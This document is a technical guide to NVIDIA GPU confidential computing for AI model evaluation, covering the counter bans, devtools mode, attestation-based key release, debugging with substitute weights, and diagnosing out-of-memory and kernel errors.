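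In the register scan with CC off, 7.94% of reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error code. With CC on, the firewall cut errors to 0.19% and returned zero for almost all other reads, so an attacker cannot tell a protected register from one that does not exist. One signal still visible is the fault pointer, for which NVIDIA reuses registers originally meant for counting memory accesses.

The largest gap is in the path used by CUDA programs, which carries the weights, prompts and kernel code. NVIDIA keeps the software for this path closed. The researchers could see it obtain encryption keys and call encryption functions, but they could not trace each piece of data, so they reported its security as unknown. They found no leak of weights or prompts there, and NVIDIA states that the bounce buffer holds only encrypted data.

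Gu and colleagues reported all their security findings to NVIDIA. They recommended encrypting the remaining metadata and either making driver calls take constant time or adding noise to the timing.

### What a blanket ban on GPU counters adds

When a tenant reads a counter inside its own CVM, the operator learns nothing directly, because the GPU encrypts the reply and the value stays in private memory unless someone exports it. The argument for disabling every counter therefore depends on less direct risks.

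Shared hardware is a weak reason for closing counters and debug ports in most configurations, because CC-on gives whole GPUs to one CVM. It would be a stronger reason if an operator divided a Blackwell server between customers.

A better reason is that firewalls can have gaps. If the counters are running, a single register exposed by mistake could let the operator monitor the job as it runs, but a disabled counter collects no data to expose. In the Intel case, for example, TDX disables the counters when the processor enters a CVM, but an attacker could still use eight core-wide counters from the core's other thread. On the GPU, more than a thousand register locations still return values to the host, and outsiders cannot check what all of them do. Disabling every counter means NVIDIA does not have to prove that each one is harmless.

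The counter ban also limits what some researchers inside the CVM can learn about a secret model. A researcher with administrator rights can read the weights directly, so the ban makes no difference in that case. A researcher who may only run approved code on the same GPU as the model could otherwise use whole-device counters to work out its layer sizes. Driver permissions can also prevent this, but they are software settings inside the CVM, so the weight owner can rely on them only if they are part of the measured image. The counter ban is part of CC-on mode, which attestation already checks.

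Gast and colleagues warn, however, that hiding CPU counters from the host would deprive cloud companies of information they use for debugging, billing and load balancing. It would also make abuse harder to detect, such as customers mining cryptocurrency against the provider's rules. They point to SGX, Intel's earlier enclave technology, which disables most counters and in which other researchers have shown that malicious programs can hide.

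The GPU ban has a similar drawback inside the CVM. A weight owner loses one way to notice that an approved evaluation is doing something unexpected, and engineers can't take the measurements that would show why a kernel is slow.

Making the counters less precise is an alternative to disabling them. *TEEcorrelate* (2025) describes a defence for CPUs that keeps each reading within 1,024 of its true value, which is accurate enough for billing and load balancing. The defence increased the duration of attacks like those Gast and colleagues demonstrated from 0.58–429 seconds to 1–775.6 days, with an estimated performance overhead of under 0.09%.

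The same amount of blurring would do little to hide the shape of a neural network. In the example at the start of this section, the GPU would make 250,000 reads of 32 bytes each. An error of 1,024 reads would shift the estimate of 4,000 neurons by only about 16. Hiding the layer's width would take much larger errors, which would also make the counters less useful to the engineer.

The value of the ban therefore depends mainly on whether the model's design is secret. If the architecture is public, a researcher would learn little new about the model from counters, and the ban mostly protects against a gap in the firewall. NVIDIA's white paper describes no setting between CC-on and devtools mode for such cases.

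## Using developer-tools mode without exposing the weights

A researcher who needs performance counters on a confidential GPU has to use devtools mode. The mode is suitable for code and substitute weights, but it removes part of the protection for real weights. The weight owner can prevent this by refusing to release the decryption key to a GPU in devtools mode. Researchers can still reproduce many faults without the real weights.

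### What devtools mode keeps and gives up

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, devtools mode keeps all encryption paths and bounce buffers active and reopens the performance counters. Someone tapping the PCIe bus would therefore still see only ciphertext. NVIDIA describes the change more broadly in a November 2026 entry in its software catalogue, saying that the security features stay on but the GPU no longer blocks developer tools from profiling and debugging.

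Based on the white paper, devtools mode probably removes only the blocks on developer tools and the restrictions on counters. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* calls CC-on the "full encryption mode", which might suggest that devtools mode encrypts less, but the white paper is more explicit.

That loss matters most inside the CVM, where a profiler could reveal the model's layer sizes and a debugger attached to the model's process could display the weights.

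The risk from outside the CVM is less certain because NVIDIA does not say whether the host can read the counters that developer-tools mode reopens. The GPU's register firewall may still block the host, but Gu and colleagues scanned the registers only with CC off and CC on, not in developer-tools mode. A weight owner should assume that the host's operator might be able to read the counters.

### Switching the mode

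A researcher inside the CVM cannot make the switch alone, because the operator sets the mode from the host. On a single server, the process has five steps:

1. The researcher saves any diagnostic files that the weight owner's rules allow, and the operator shuts down the CVM.
2. The operator selects devtools mode with NVIDIA's administration script. The card stores the choice in permanent memory but does not apply it yet.
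3. The operator resets the GPU. The reset wipes its memory and registers, destroys its encryption keys and applies the new mode.
4. The operator starts a CVM and assigns the GPU to it. The driver and the GPU agree on new keys.
5. The researcher checks the mode and starts the program from the beginning.

On a cluster run with Kubernetes, which assigns jobs to machines, an administrator can request a mode by labelling a machine. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains that its software then changes the mode and resets the GPU without first moving users' jobs off the machine. Any running jobs the administrator has not moved will be lost. The page lists on, off and Protected PCIe as valid labels, while NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the same software lists on, off and devtools. Administrators should therefore test the devtools label on an empty machine before relying on it.

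Switching a failing production job into devtools mode requires resetting the GPU and shutting down the CVM, so the job's running state is lost. The reset erases the weights, the intermediate tensors and any corrupted values on the GPU, and the shutdown erases the program's ordinary memory. If a fault appears nine hours into a run, reproducing it may take another nine hours. Files on the CVM's encrypted disk can survive, but a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state) contains real weights, so it should not be used in the devtools environment.

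Having to reset the GPU to enter devtools mode is inconvenient, but it protects the weight owner. The reset removes the model, so an operator cannot quietly switch modes with the model still loaded and then read the counters.

Google Cloud warns that in CC-on mode, restarting the background service that keeps the NVIDIA driver loaded may force a reboot of the virtual machine. This can destroy a job's state, so a researcher should save the evidence before restarting the service.

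The setting survives reboots, so the operator has to switch back to CC-on explicitly, which needs another reset. A machine can also end up in devtools mode by accident. The user who started the forum thread noticed that NVIDIA's deployment guide used devtools in its example of setting the mode. An administrator who copied that example would have had a working GPU with encrypted transfers and little reason to suspect that the setting was wrong.

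### Why the ready flag is not enough

In CC-on mode, the driver waits only for the ready flag before letting CUDA programs run, although Nertney and Mandakolathur write that these programs can run only after attestation succeeds. According to NVIDIA's attestation toolkit documentation, passing attestation does not set the flag, so the user or the management software has to set it with the command `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`. NVIDIA's older local verifier can set the flag itself based on the attestation result, but NVIDIA notes that it needs administrator rights to do so.

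An administrator inside the CVM can therefore set the flag without attesting the GPU. The flag helps a careful team avoid starting too early, but it does not stop someone who wants to skip the check. NVIDIA warns that clearing the flag after attestation stops the driver from loading until the whole virtual machine is reset, so it is also a poor way to pause a job.

Because devtools mode sets the flag automatically, a program can begin work before anyone has checked an attestation report. This puts the researcher's secrets at risk as well as the owner's. For example, a script that uploads unreleased test questions as soon as the GPU responds would send them to an unverified machine. Researchers should delay the upload until after attestation, just as the owner withholds the key until then.

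### How devtools mode shows in attestation

A GPU in devtools mode fails attestation, as NVIDIA's R580 notes warn, and the result reaches the key-release service as a signed set of claims, which are named fields with values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists several that the service can test:

| Claim | Value to require | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | `true` | The attestation as a whole succeeded |
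| `measres` | `success` | The GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's reference values |
| `dbgstat` | `disabled` | The GPU's debug facilities are off |
| `secboot` | `true` | The GPU started with secure boot on |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | `true` | The report answers this request and is not a recording |

NVIDIA does not state that devtools mode changes `dbgstat`, the obvious claim to check when detecting the mode. An owner can find out which claims change by putting a test GPU into devtools mode and requesting a report. The test takes one reset and also shows whether the policy rejects a GPU in devtools mode, and whether it does so because of a claim that the mode changes.

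A service should accept only the exact value for a successful measurement check and reject everything else, including a missing claim. A failed check gives the value `fail` in the current claims format but `comparison-fail` in one older format, so a service that rejects only `fail` would let the older value through.

On a machine with several GPUs, the service needs to check each one. Intel's attestation service can attest up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request and returns an overall result and claims for each device.

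Suppose a key service checks the CPU's evidence but not the GPU's. The operator sets the GPU to devtools mode, resets it and starts the approved CVM image. The image has not changed, so the CPU's report matches the owner's policy and the service sends the key. Software in the CVM decrypts the weights and copies them to the GPU over the encrypted path. The ready flag is already set, so the model starts and answers prompts normally.

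The counters are now active while the real model runs, though nothing has leaked yet and no error has appeared. A researcher whose account allows profiling or debugging can measure the model's layers or copy its weights out of GPU memory. The exposure persists across reboots until someone checks the mode.

With a correct policy, the key-release service stops the same sequence before sending the key, so the weights stay encrypted on disk.

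### Debug settings on the CPU

The CPU has its own debug settings, which are more dangerous than devtools mode because they can expose the CVM's memory to the operator. That memory holds the decryption key and usually, for a time, the decrypted weights, so the operator could read the model even with the GPU in CC-on mode.

In Intel TDX, debug mode is one bit in each CVM's attributes. When the bit is on, the host's hypervisor can access the CVM's CPU state and private memory (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). For Linux running in such a CVM, a change by Shutemov (2023), in *x86/tdx*, downgrades one memory-safety check to a warning so that developers get a useful trace of the failure.

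AMD SEV-SNP puts the equivalent setting in a guest policy, a set of flags that restrict what the host may do to a running CVM. A proposed patch for *KVM*, Linux's built-in hypervisor, checks this policy when the host tries to inspect a CVM's saved CPU state. If the policy allows debugging, the code calls AMD's firmware to decrypt the state. Otherwise, it stops.

The patch also shows that debug settings copied from older guides can have the opposite effect under SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP has a flag that allows debugging, whereas the earlier SEV technology has one that forbids it, so setting the flag to zero blocks debugging under SEV-SNP but permits it under SEV.

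The operator launches the CVM and could choose either debug setting, but cannot hide the choice because both appear in the CPU's signed attestation report. QEMU is the software that commonly launches these machines. According to its guide to the older SEV, a hypervisor may read the policy, but changing it produces a bad measurement.

Engineers can profile CPU code without setting the debug bit. TDX has a separate attribute that lets a CVM use the processor's performance-monitoring features without giving the host access to the CVM's memory. A key policy can therefore allow CPU profiling and still reject debug mode.

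Kostal and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose a common format for reporting the CPU, the guest system and the GPUs together. Their draft, written for Microsoft's cloud, also includes fields for debuggers inside the guest, such as whether kernel debugging was on at start-up. They expect the owner to release secrets only if every component passes. Another field records whether the components are provably bound to each other. Such binding prevents an operator from pairing a devtools GPU with a clean report from a different GPU. The field is optional and can read "unknown", so the owner should require "true".

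A policy should check more than the overall verdict. In the draft's example, the CPU passes even though its security version is marked "OutOfDate" and two Intel security advisories apply to it. The GPU part of the format has no separate debug field, so an owner using the format depends on NVIDIA's verifier to fail a GPU in devtools mode.

### Reproducing a fault with substitute weights

The safest way to use devtools mode is to keep separate production and debug environments. Production runs in CC-on mode with the real weights. The debug environment runs in devtools mode with random or public weights and has no access to production keys. Both should use the same GPU model, driver, CUDA toolkit and program.

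Random weights are best when the fault depends on the model's exact dimensions, because a script can fill tensors of any shape. Public weights behave more like a trained model but usually have different dimensions. Random weights of the right shapes still disclose the real model's layer sizes, so an owner who wants to keep the design secret may prefer a public model that uses the same kernels.

A researcher can work through the fault in this order:

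1. Before stopping the production job, record the error text, software versions, settings, tensor shapes, number formats, prompt lengths and loading order. Keep any core dump inside the CVM.
2. Run the substitute weights in CC-on mode, which needs no reset. If the fault appears, it does not depend on the real weights.
3. Ask the operator to put a spare GPU into devtools mode. Run the same test there with no tools attached, then add one tool at a time.
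4. Fix the fault and run the test again in devtools mode.
5. Run the fixed program in CC-on mode, first with the substitute weights and then with the real ones.

The second step separates two changes that would otherwise happen together. If a researcher changes both the weights and the mode and a fault disappears, either change could be the reason. The last step is also important because a program's timing can differ between modes, and a fix that works in one may not work in the other.

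The program also needs a way to start without the production key, which it will not receive in devtools mode. Building a substitute-weights option into the measured image from the beginning is better than waiting for a new approval during an emergency.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher writes a small kernel that adds a chosen vector to a closed model's activations (the intermediate values for each token) to study how the model responds. Each token has 5,120 two-byte values, and the kernel handles tokens in groups of 64. A 960-token prompt works, but a 1,000-token prompt crashes with an illegal memory access.

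The researcher records the shapes and writes a test that fills the model with random weights and sends 1,000 random tokens through it. The test crashes in CC-on mode too, so neither the real weights nor the wording of the prompt causes the crash.

The operator then puts a spare GPU into devtools mode. A debugger stops the program at a write to token number 1,000, but the valid numbers run from 0 to 999. The error occurs because 960 tokens fill exactly 15 groups, while 1,000 tokens need 16, which have room for 1,024. The kernel treats the 24 missing tokens as if they existed and writes 245,760 bytes past the end of the tensor.

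The fix is one line that skips any token beyond the end of the prompt. The researcher tests it with 1, 63, 64, 65, 1,000 and 1,024 tokens, because errors of this kind tend to appear at the edges of a group. After the test passes in both modes, the weight owner reviews the change and approves the new measurement. The researcher then runs the original prompt on the real model.

The stray write might not have crashed the job. GPU software often reserves memory in large blocks, so the extra bytes could have landed in another tensor and silently corrupted it. Whether this happens depends on what sits next to the activations in memory, so the test should load tensors of the same sizes in the same order as the real job.

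### Which faults survive the substitution

Faults that depend on sizes and positions usually survive, and faults that depend on values often do not.

| Fault | Does it appear with random weights? | What makes the test closer |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched tensor shapes | Yes | The same configuration file |
| A launch that requests too many threads or too much memory | Yes | The same batch size and GPU model |
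| An out-of-bounds access based on position | Usually | The same prompt lengths and loading order |
| Numerical overflow | Often not | Weights with a realistic spread of values |
| An overfull buffer for one expert | Often not | A replay of the real routing counts |
| A fault late in a long answer | Only if the answer is as long | A fixed output length |
| A fault that one particular prompt triggers | Rarely | The real weights, in most cases |

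Overflow occurs when a number becomes too large for its format. The largest number in the 16-bit format FP16 is 65,504, so multiplying 300 by 300 overflows. Trained models can produce a few unusually large activations that small random weights never would, so a test with small random weights can miss an overflow that occurs in the real model. Random weights that are too large cause overflows that the real model does not have. The owner can help by supplying the average and spread of each layer's weights, which reveals far less than the weights would.

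In models with expert routing, each token goes to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Suppose a model has 64 experts and picks eight for each of 4,096 tokens. With even routing, each expert receives 512 tokens. If a real prompt sends 30% of the tokens to one expert, that expert receives 1,229 and overflows a buffer built for 1,024. A model with random weights may never route tokens this unevenly. If the owner agrees to release the counts from the failed run, the researcher can replace the routing step with one that replays them.

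A trained model ends its answer by producing a special token, but a model with random weights rarely produces that token and tends to continue to the length limit. It can then run out of memory when the real model would not, so the test should stop after the same number of tokens as the failed job.

### When the fault needs the real weights

If a fault disappears with every reasonable substitute for the weights, the weight owner's engineer can debug it for the researcher. The engineer may already have permission to see the weights and can often reproduce the fault on the owner's hardware, where every tool works. The researcher receives a short explanation or a fix and never handles a trace or dump.

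This arrangement protects the weights but can expose the researcher's work. To reproduce the fault, the engineer may need the prompt that caused it, which could be an unreleased test question. The researcher can try to find a prompt that is safe to share and triggers the same fault. The engineer's time is also scarce. Having the model's developer repair the evaluation code also makes the evaluation less independent.

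The other option is a time-limited exception, in which the owner's key service accepts a devtools report from one named machine for a few hours. The time limit only stops the service from sending the key again. It cannot take back a key that the CVM already has or erase weights already in memory. The sample token in Kostal and colleagues' draft is valid for eight hours, and they note that an attestation result describes the machine only as it was when it collected the evidence.

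If an owner grants an exception, the debug session should use a copy of the weights encrypted with its own key, so that the production key never enters the debug environment. The copy can be smaller than the full model if the fault occurs in a single layer. After the session, the operator should shut down the CVM and reset the GPU, and the owner should delete the copy.

Substitute weights should be the first choice because they put nothing valuable at risk. The second choice should be to have the owner's engineer investigate. An exception makes sense only when investigating a fault requires the real weights and the counters at the same time, and nobody already trusted with the weights can do it. Such cases should be rare, because replayed routing counts and realistic weight statistics reproduce many of the faults that plain random weights miss.

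### Checklist for the weight owner

- Release the production key only if both the CPU and every GPU pass attestation, with a fresh nonce and proof that they belong to the same machine.
- Require `dbgstat` to read `disabled`, and reject missing or unfamiliar values.
- Reject any CVM whose TDX debug attribute or SEV-SNP debug policy allows the host to read its memory.
- Put a test GPU into devtools mode and confirm that the key service refuses it. Repeat the test after each change to the driver, verifier or policy.
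- Do not treat the GPU's ready flag as evidence of attestation.
- Give the debug environment its own storage and credentials, with no route to the production key or real checkpoints.
- Decide whether the model's layer sizes are secret before allowing random weights of the same shapes.
- After a debugging session, have the operator restore CC-on mode and reset the GPU, then attest the machine again before releasing the key.

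## Diagnosing out-of-memory errors

Out-of-memory errors are among the easier failures to diagnose in CC-on mode, because software inside the CVM does most of the memory accounting. The machine-learning framework records each block of memory it allocates, and the driver can report how much each process holds, both without using the performance counters.

### Reading the framework's error

PyTorch obtains GPU memory from CUDA in large segments and splits them into blocks for tensors. When a program frees a tensor, PyTorch usually keeps the block for reuse. It therefore reports both allocated memory, which tensors occupy, and reserved memory, which also includes the unused blocks it is holding.

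PyTorch's error message normally gives the size of the failed request, the free memory on the GPU, the memory PyTorch has reserved, and how much of that tensors occupy. Suppose a 6 GB request fails on a 183 GB GPU with 4 GB free. PyTorch has reserved 172 GB, and tensors occupy 150 GB of it. The other 22 GB is unused, but no single gap is large enough for the request.

Fragmentation caused this error. PyTorch returns completely empty segments to the driver and tries again before it raises the error, so the unused 22 GB must be scattered among segments that still hold tensors. PyTorch's `expandable_segments` setting often helps. It should work in CC-on, since NVIDIA's operations guide does not list the CUDA calls behind it as unsupported. If tensors had occupied 171 GB of the 172 GB, the GPU would have been full, and the job would need a smaller batch or a shorter input.

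In the example, PyTorch also accounts for only 172 GB of the 179 GB in use on the GPU, leaving 7 GB unexplained. *Understanding CUDA Memory Usage* (2023) warns that PyTorch's records omit memory that other software, such as NCCL (NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs), obtains directly from CUDA. `torch.cuda.device_memory_used()` returns the driver's total for comparison. If the difference is large, the engineer should look for a second process on the GPU before changing the model's settings.

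### Checking free memory with the driver

The command `nvidia-smi -q -d MEMORY` prints the GPU's total, reserved, used and free memory. With drivers that support confidential computing, it also prints a separate block for the protected region. A job can run out of memory when this region is full, even if the figures for the whole GPU still show a little free memory.

Monitoring scripts can get the same information from NVML. NVIDIA's *Device Queries* lists one call for the sizes of the protected and unprotected regions and another for protected memory in use. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) also lists protected memory use for each process, which helps when an evaluation program and a model server share a GPU. A protected memory total of zero can mean that the GPU has no confidential mode, and does not mean that the memory is full. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential Compute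 memory attributes are reported as zero on unsupported GPU*, a user got zeros from an old graphics card without that mode.

These readings work in CC-on mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same B200 server with CC on and off. In both modes, it reported 183 GB of usable memory per GPU, with about 156 GB in use after loading a 120-billion-parameter model.

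### Recording the allocation history

The error message shows how full the GPU was but not which code filled it. PyTorch can record every allocation and release, with the lines of source code that led to each one. The program turns this on with `torch.cuda.memory._record_memory_history()` and saves the result with `torch.cuda.memory._dump_snapshot()`. The second call belongs in the program's error handler, because the history disappears when the process exits.

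An out-of-memory event in the saved file includes the size of the failed request and the memory that CUDA still reported as free. An engineer can then list the blocks in use at that moment and group them by the source line that allocated them. If one line accounts for many more blocks than it should, the program is probably keeping tensors it no longer needs. For example, it might add each prompt's activations to a list and never clear the list.

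Recording adds about two microseconds per event by PyTorch's estimate, so a million events add about two seconds. Memory use is a bigger concern, because each entry takes several kilobytes of CPU memory and the default settings place no practical limit on the number of entries. At 4 KB each, 100,000 entries take 400 MB, while 50 million would take 200 GB and could exhaust the CVM's memory. Setting `max_entries` keeps only the most recent events, which are usually the useful ones.

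PyTorch's documentation does not mention CC, but the recorder should work in CC-on because it runs inside PyTorch's own allocator and uses neither CUPTI nor the performance counters. Recording a few small allocations before the real job will show whether it does. A limitation unrelated to CC is that recording fails when PyTorch uses CUDA's own allocator, `cudaMallocAsync`, according to a user in a PyTorch forum thread. Anyone who has switched to that allocator to reduce fragmentation has to switch back before recording.

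PyTorch's graphical viewer runs in a browser and does not upload the snapshot, but using it usually means copying the file out of the CVM. A snapshot can reveal the sizes of the model's tensors, so running a short script inside the CVM to total the blocks is often better.

### Finding the size at which the job fails

If the cause is still unclear, the engineer can rerun the job with different batch sizes or input lengths. They can find the limit quickly by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a size that works and one that fails. For example, if a batch of 32 works and 64 fails, the next run should use 48.

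The peak memory of successful runs is as informative as the limit. Suppose a batch of 8 peaks at 60 GB and a batch of 16 at 84 GB. Each extra item uses 3 GB, and the fixed part, mostly weights, uses 36 GB. On a GPU with 182 GB available, 48 items should fit. If the job fails at 30, memory use is growing for another reason, such as fragmentation or a leak. This linear estimate can fail for input length, because some attention code creates tensors that grow with the square of the length.

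Each size should run in a new process because a failed attempt can leave memory fragmented. In CC-on, NVIDIA's persistence mode has to be on so that the driver stays loaded between runs. The engineer should check that used memory returns to its starting level after each run.

This test is harder to apply to programs that serve language models, because their total memory use barely changes with the number of requests. They commonly reserve a fixed fraction of GPU memory at start-up for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read. If such a program runs out of memory during start-up or on its first long prompt, lowering that fraction is usually the right fix.

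### Why pinned memory changes the accounts

On an ordinary machine, a program can pin a buffer in CPU memory, which fixes it in place so that the GPU can access it directly. A GPU cannot directly access a CVM's private memory, so CUDA treats buffers from its pinned-memory calls, `cudaMallocHost` and `cudaHostAlloc`, as managed memory, which the driver moves between the CPU and GPU as each needs it.

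NVIDIA's R550 notes list calls that use pinned memory as unsupported and recommend managed memory instead. According to NVIDIA's later operations guide, however, a pointer from `cudaMallocHost` is valid in Protected PCIe mode, though CUDA classifies it as managed device memory. An allocation can therefore succeed without producing an ordinary pinned buffer.

This affects GPU memory because compute engines can't operate outside the protected region, a restriction Gu and colleagues describe. Data in a managed buffer has to move there before a GPU kernel can read it. Suppose a program keeps 20 GB of rarely used data in pinned CPU memory and lets kernels read it directly. The buffer takes no GPU memory on an ordinary machine, but could take up to 20 GB in CC-on mode. PyTorch's GPU total would not include that memory, so the engineer would see only an unexplained gap between PyTorch's figure and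 the driver's.

A tool that sorts buffers by CUDA's classification may also make the opposite mistake and count this buffer as GPU memory while its contents are still on the CPU.

According to *PAGE404* (2026), data in managed memory moves on demand, so a program's working set can exceed the GPU's capacity. A large pinned buffer is therefore more likely to slow a job down than to crash it. To test whether the driver makes room in time, an engineer can read a 10 GB pinned buffer from a GPU kernel, then request a tensor that fits only if the driver moves that buffer out.

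PyTorch can include pinned buffers in its history with `record_pinned_host_memory=True`, although the viewer does not display them yet. The simplest fix is to turn pinning off. Asad and Grunseid did this in their serving software because they found that pinning brings no benefit under CC.

### Failures that resemble GPU memory exhaustion

Several other limits can stop a job while the GPU still has plenty of free memory.

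| Cause | Typical sign | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The CVM's own memory is full | The process ends with "Killed" or exit code 137 | `free -h` and the system log |
| Linux's bounce buffer is full | Disk or network errors, often while loading weights | The system log, for `swiotlb` |
| Too many CUDA contexts | A new process fails at start-up while older ones keep running | The number of processes using the GPU |
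| A program tries to register host memory | `CUDA_ERROR_NOT_SUPPORTED` | Calls to `cudaHostRegister` |

**CVM memory.** Weights pass through the CVM's memory on their way to the GPU, and some loaders hold the whole model there. If eight processes each load their own copy of a 100 GB model, they need 800 GB. The CVM may also have less memory than the server's specifications suggest. NVIDIA warns that with versions of QEMU that lack a recent fix, a host can give its virtual machines at most half its memory, which is 1 TB on a 2 TB server.

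**Linux's bounce buffer.** The Linux kernel has its own bounce buffer, called swiotlb, for a confidential VM's disk and network traffic. According to the kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb*, a confidential VM sets aside about 6% of its memory for this buffer at boot, up to 1 GiB, a cap reached by any VM with more than about 17 GiB of memory. Google Cloud gives a default of only 64 MB for its confidential VMs, so the actual size is worth checking in the boot log.

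A "swiotlb full" error can also occur when the buffer has space, because a single request cannot exceed 256 KiB. Usage figures under `/sys/kernel/debug/swiotlb` help distinguish the two cases. If the buffer is too small, the administrator can enlarge it with a boot parameter, though the weight owner may have to approve a new measurement.

Enlarging this buffer probably won't help with GPU transfers. When Asad and Grunseid traced it in CC-on mode, they saw only disk and network traffic, because NVIDIA's driver manages separate buffers for the GPU. But a participant in a 2026 discussion of a Linux patch, *x86/pci-dma*, cited eight-GPU machines as a reason for a larger buffer. The trace is better evidence of how NVIDIA's driver behaves, though it covers only one version.

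A CUDA context holds a process's state on the GPU, and each process normally creates its own. According to NVIDIA's R550 notes, a system in CC mode can have at most 18 contexts at once, because the GPU has a limited number of secure channels for its copy engines. If a researcher starts 20 small evaluation processes, the last two may fail even though nearly all the GPU's memory is free.

NVIDIA's R580 notes no longer list the figure of 18, and its operations guide says the maximum depends on the system and the GPU. An engineer can find it by starting minimal processes one at a time until one fails. The remedy is to run the evaluations in fewer processes, because NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, the usual way to share a GPU among many processes, is unavailable under CC. Video jobs can also reach a limit on decoder sessions. The R580 notes describe a bug on Blackwell that allows only 28 sessions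 if each has its own context, but 190 if they share one.

Some libraries that move tensors to CPU memory pin an existing buffer with `cudaHostRegister`, which confidential computing mode does not allow. The library may report this as a general memory allocation failure, hiding the original error. Reducing the batch size will not help, but turning off the library's pinning option should avoid the call.

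### How much memory CC takes

Asad and Grunseid found one direct source of memory overhead on the B200, a 700 MB reservation that the driver makes at start-up for data it moves into protected memory. The reservation takes about 0.4% of the GPU's 183 GB and does not grow with the workload.

For a language model, the practical effect is a slightly smaller key-value cache. For each token, every layer stores a key and a value for each of its key-value heads. A model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and two-byte values needs:

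36 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token

The 700 MB reservation can hold the cache for about 4,700 tokens. A single 32,768-token prompt needs 4.8 GB, almost seven times as much.

Suppose a serving program may use 90% of the available memory, and the weights and working space take 20.7 GB. With CC off, the program can use 164.7 GB, which leaves 144 GB for the cache, enough for about 977,000 tokens. With CC on, 182.3 GB is available, so the program's 90% share shrinks by 630 MB and the cache holds about 4,300 fewer tokens. This affects a job that worked with CC off only if its cache was already more than 99.5% full.

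Confidential computing (CC) mode reserves about 700 MB of GPU memory, so it can explain an out-of-memory error in a job that was within that amount of the limit. It can also explain one in a job that relies on large pinned buffers. It cannot directly explain a shortage of tens of gigabytes in a job that uses neither pinned nor managed memory. Because the reservation is fixed, CC is also unlikely to cause a steady rise in memory use over several hours. The 700 MB figure comes from one GPU model and one driver version. On other hardware, the engineer can measure the reservation by comparing free memory on an idle GPU with CC on and off.

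The most direct test is to run the job with CC off on the same kind of GPU, using random weights of the same shapes and keeping the input and output lengths the same. If the job still fails, CC is not the cause.

### What to tell a researcher outside the CVM

A researcher who receives only filtered output may see nothing more than "job failed". A short record with the figures from the earlier example would be enough to identify fragmentation:

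| Item | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of the job | Reading the prompt | Separates loading failures from those that depend on the input |
| Failed request | 6 GB | Shows whether one large tensor caused the failure |
| Peak allocated memory | 150 GB | Shows how much the tensors needed |
| Reserved memory at failure | 172 GB | Reveals fragmentation |
| Free GPU memory at failure | 4 GB | Reveals memory use outside PyTorch |
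| Batch size and input length | 12 prompts of 16,000 tokens | Lets the researcher choose a smaller test |
| Exit code and matching log messages | 1; none | Helps to rule out the CVM's memory and the Linux bounce buffer |

The program should reset PyTorch's peak counter at the start of each phase, or a high peak during loading will hide a lower one later. It can write most of the record when it catches the error. But if Linux kills the program for using too much CVM memory, it cannot write anything, so a small supervising process should save the exit code and the last known phase.

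Rounding memory sizes to the nearest 0.1 GB reveals less about the model's dimensions and rarely affects the diagnosis. If every rerun needs approval, the submitted script can automatically retry at half the batch size and report which batch sizes worked.

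## Diagnosing kernel failures and crashes

An out-of-memory error usually appears at the line that requested the memory, but a crash inside a kernel often appears at a later line, so an engineer can end up searching the wrong part of the program. Most methods for finding the source of a crash should work in CC-on mode. However, CC also causes some failures itself, and a few of them look like ordinary bugs or broken hardware.

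### Why errors appear late

When a program launches a kernel, the CPU queues it and continues without waiting for the GPU. Suppose a program launches kernels A, B and C and then copies the result to the CPU. If A reads an invalid address, the program may not receive the error until the copy, and the Python traceback will point to the copy.

CUDA catches some mistakes at launch, such as a request for more threads per block than the GPU allows. Errors that occur while a kernel is running appear later. After an illegal memory access, later CUDA calls in the same process return the same error, so only the first one is useful. The process then has to restart.

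The GPU can delay error reports further, because a warp (a group of 32 threads that run together) can keep executing instructions after a fault. In an example from NVIDIA's cuda-gdb manual, a thread in block 3 makes an invalid write at line 16, but the debugger first reports line 17 in block 1. If the warp finishes before the hardware recognises the fault, the error may never appear. The compiler option `--make-errors-visible-at-exit` adds instructions that prevent this but slow the program somewhat.

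### Reading the error code and the driver log

The first CUDA error narrows down the cause, although several codes have more than one explanation.

| Error | Usual meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| `CUDA_ERROR_NOT_SUPPORTED` | The program made a call that CC does not allow | Find the call and replace it |
| `cudaErrorInvalidConfiguration` | The launch asked for an impossible number of threads or blocks | Check the launch dimensions |
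| `cudaErrorIllegalAddress` | A kernel accessed memory outside its allocations | Run a memory checker |
| `cudaErrorLaunchFailure` | A kernel or copy failed for an unspecified reason | Read the driver log |
| `cudaErrorAssert` | A check inside a kernel failed | Read the assertion message |
| `cudaErrorECCUncorrectable` | GPU memory had an error that the hardware could not correct | Tell the operator |

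The driver also records the same failure in Xid messages, which appear in the CVM's kernel log because the driver runs inside the CVM. NVIDIA's operations guide tells operators not to install the driver on the host, so the operator normally has no Xid messages and the researcher has to collect them.

The command `journalctl -k | grep NVRM` finds NVIDIA driver errors on most Linux systems. Searching for "NVRM: Xid" gives a cleaner list but misses other driver errors, such as the failed assertion that a user in the thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* found in the log after switching an H800 to CC-on.

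NVIDIA's *Xid Errors* explains the common numbers:

| Xid | Meaning | Usual source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | GPU exception, typically an out-of-bounds access | Application | Run a memory checker |
| 31 | GPU memory page fault | Application | Run a memory checker |
| 43 | The application hit a software fault, but the GPU is healthy | Application | Fix and restart it |
| 45 | The driver cleaned up after an application stopped | An earlier error, or someone stopping the job | Look for an earlier message |
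| 48 | Uncorrectable memory error | Hardware | Reset the GPU or reboot |
| 74 | NVLink error | The link, or the device at the other end | Reset, and check the other GPUs |
| 79 | The driver cannot reach the GPU over PCIe | Often hardware | Contact the operator |
| 94 | Memory error confined to one application | Often hardware | Restart the application and reset the GPU later |
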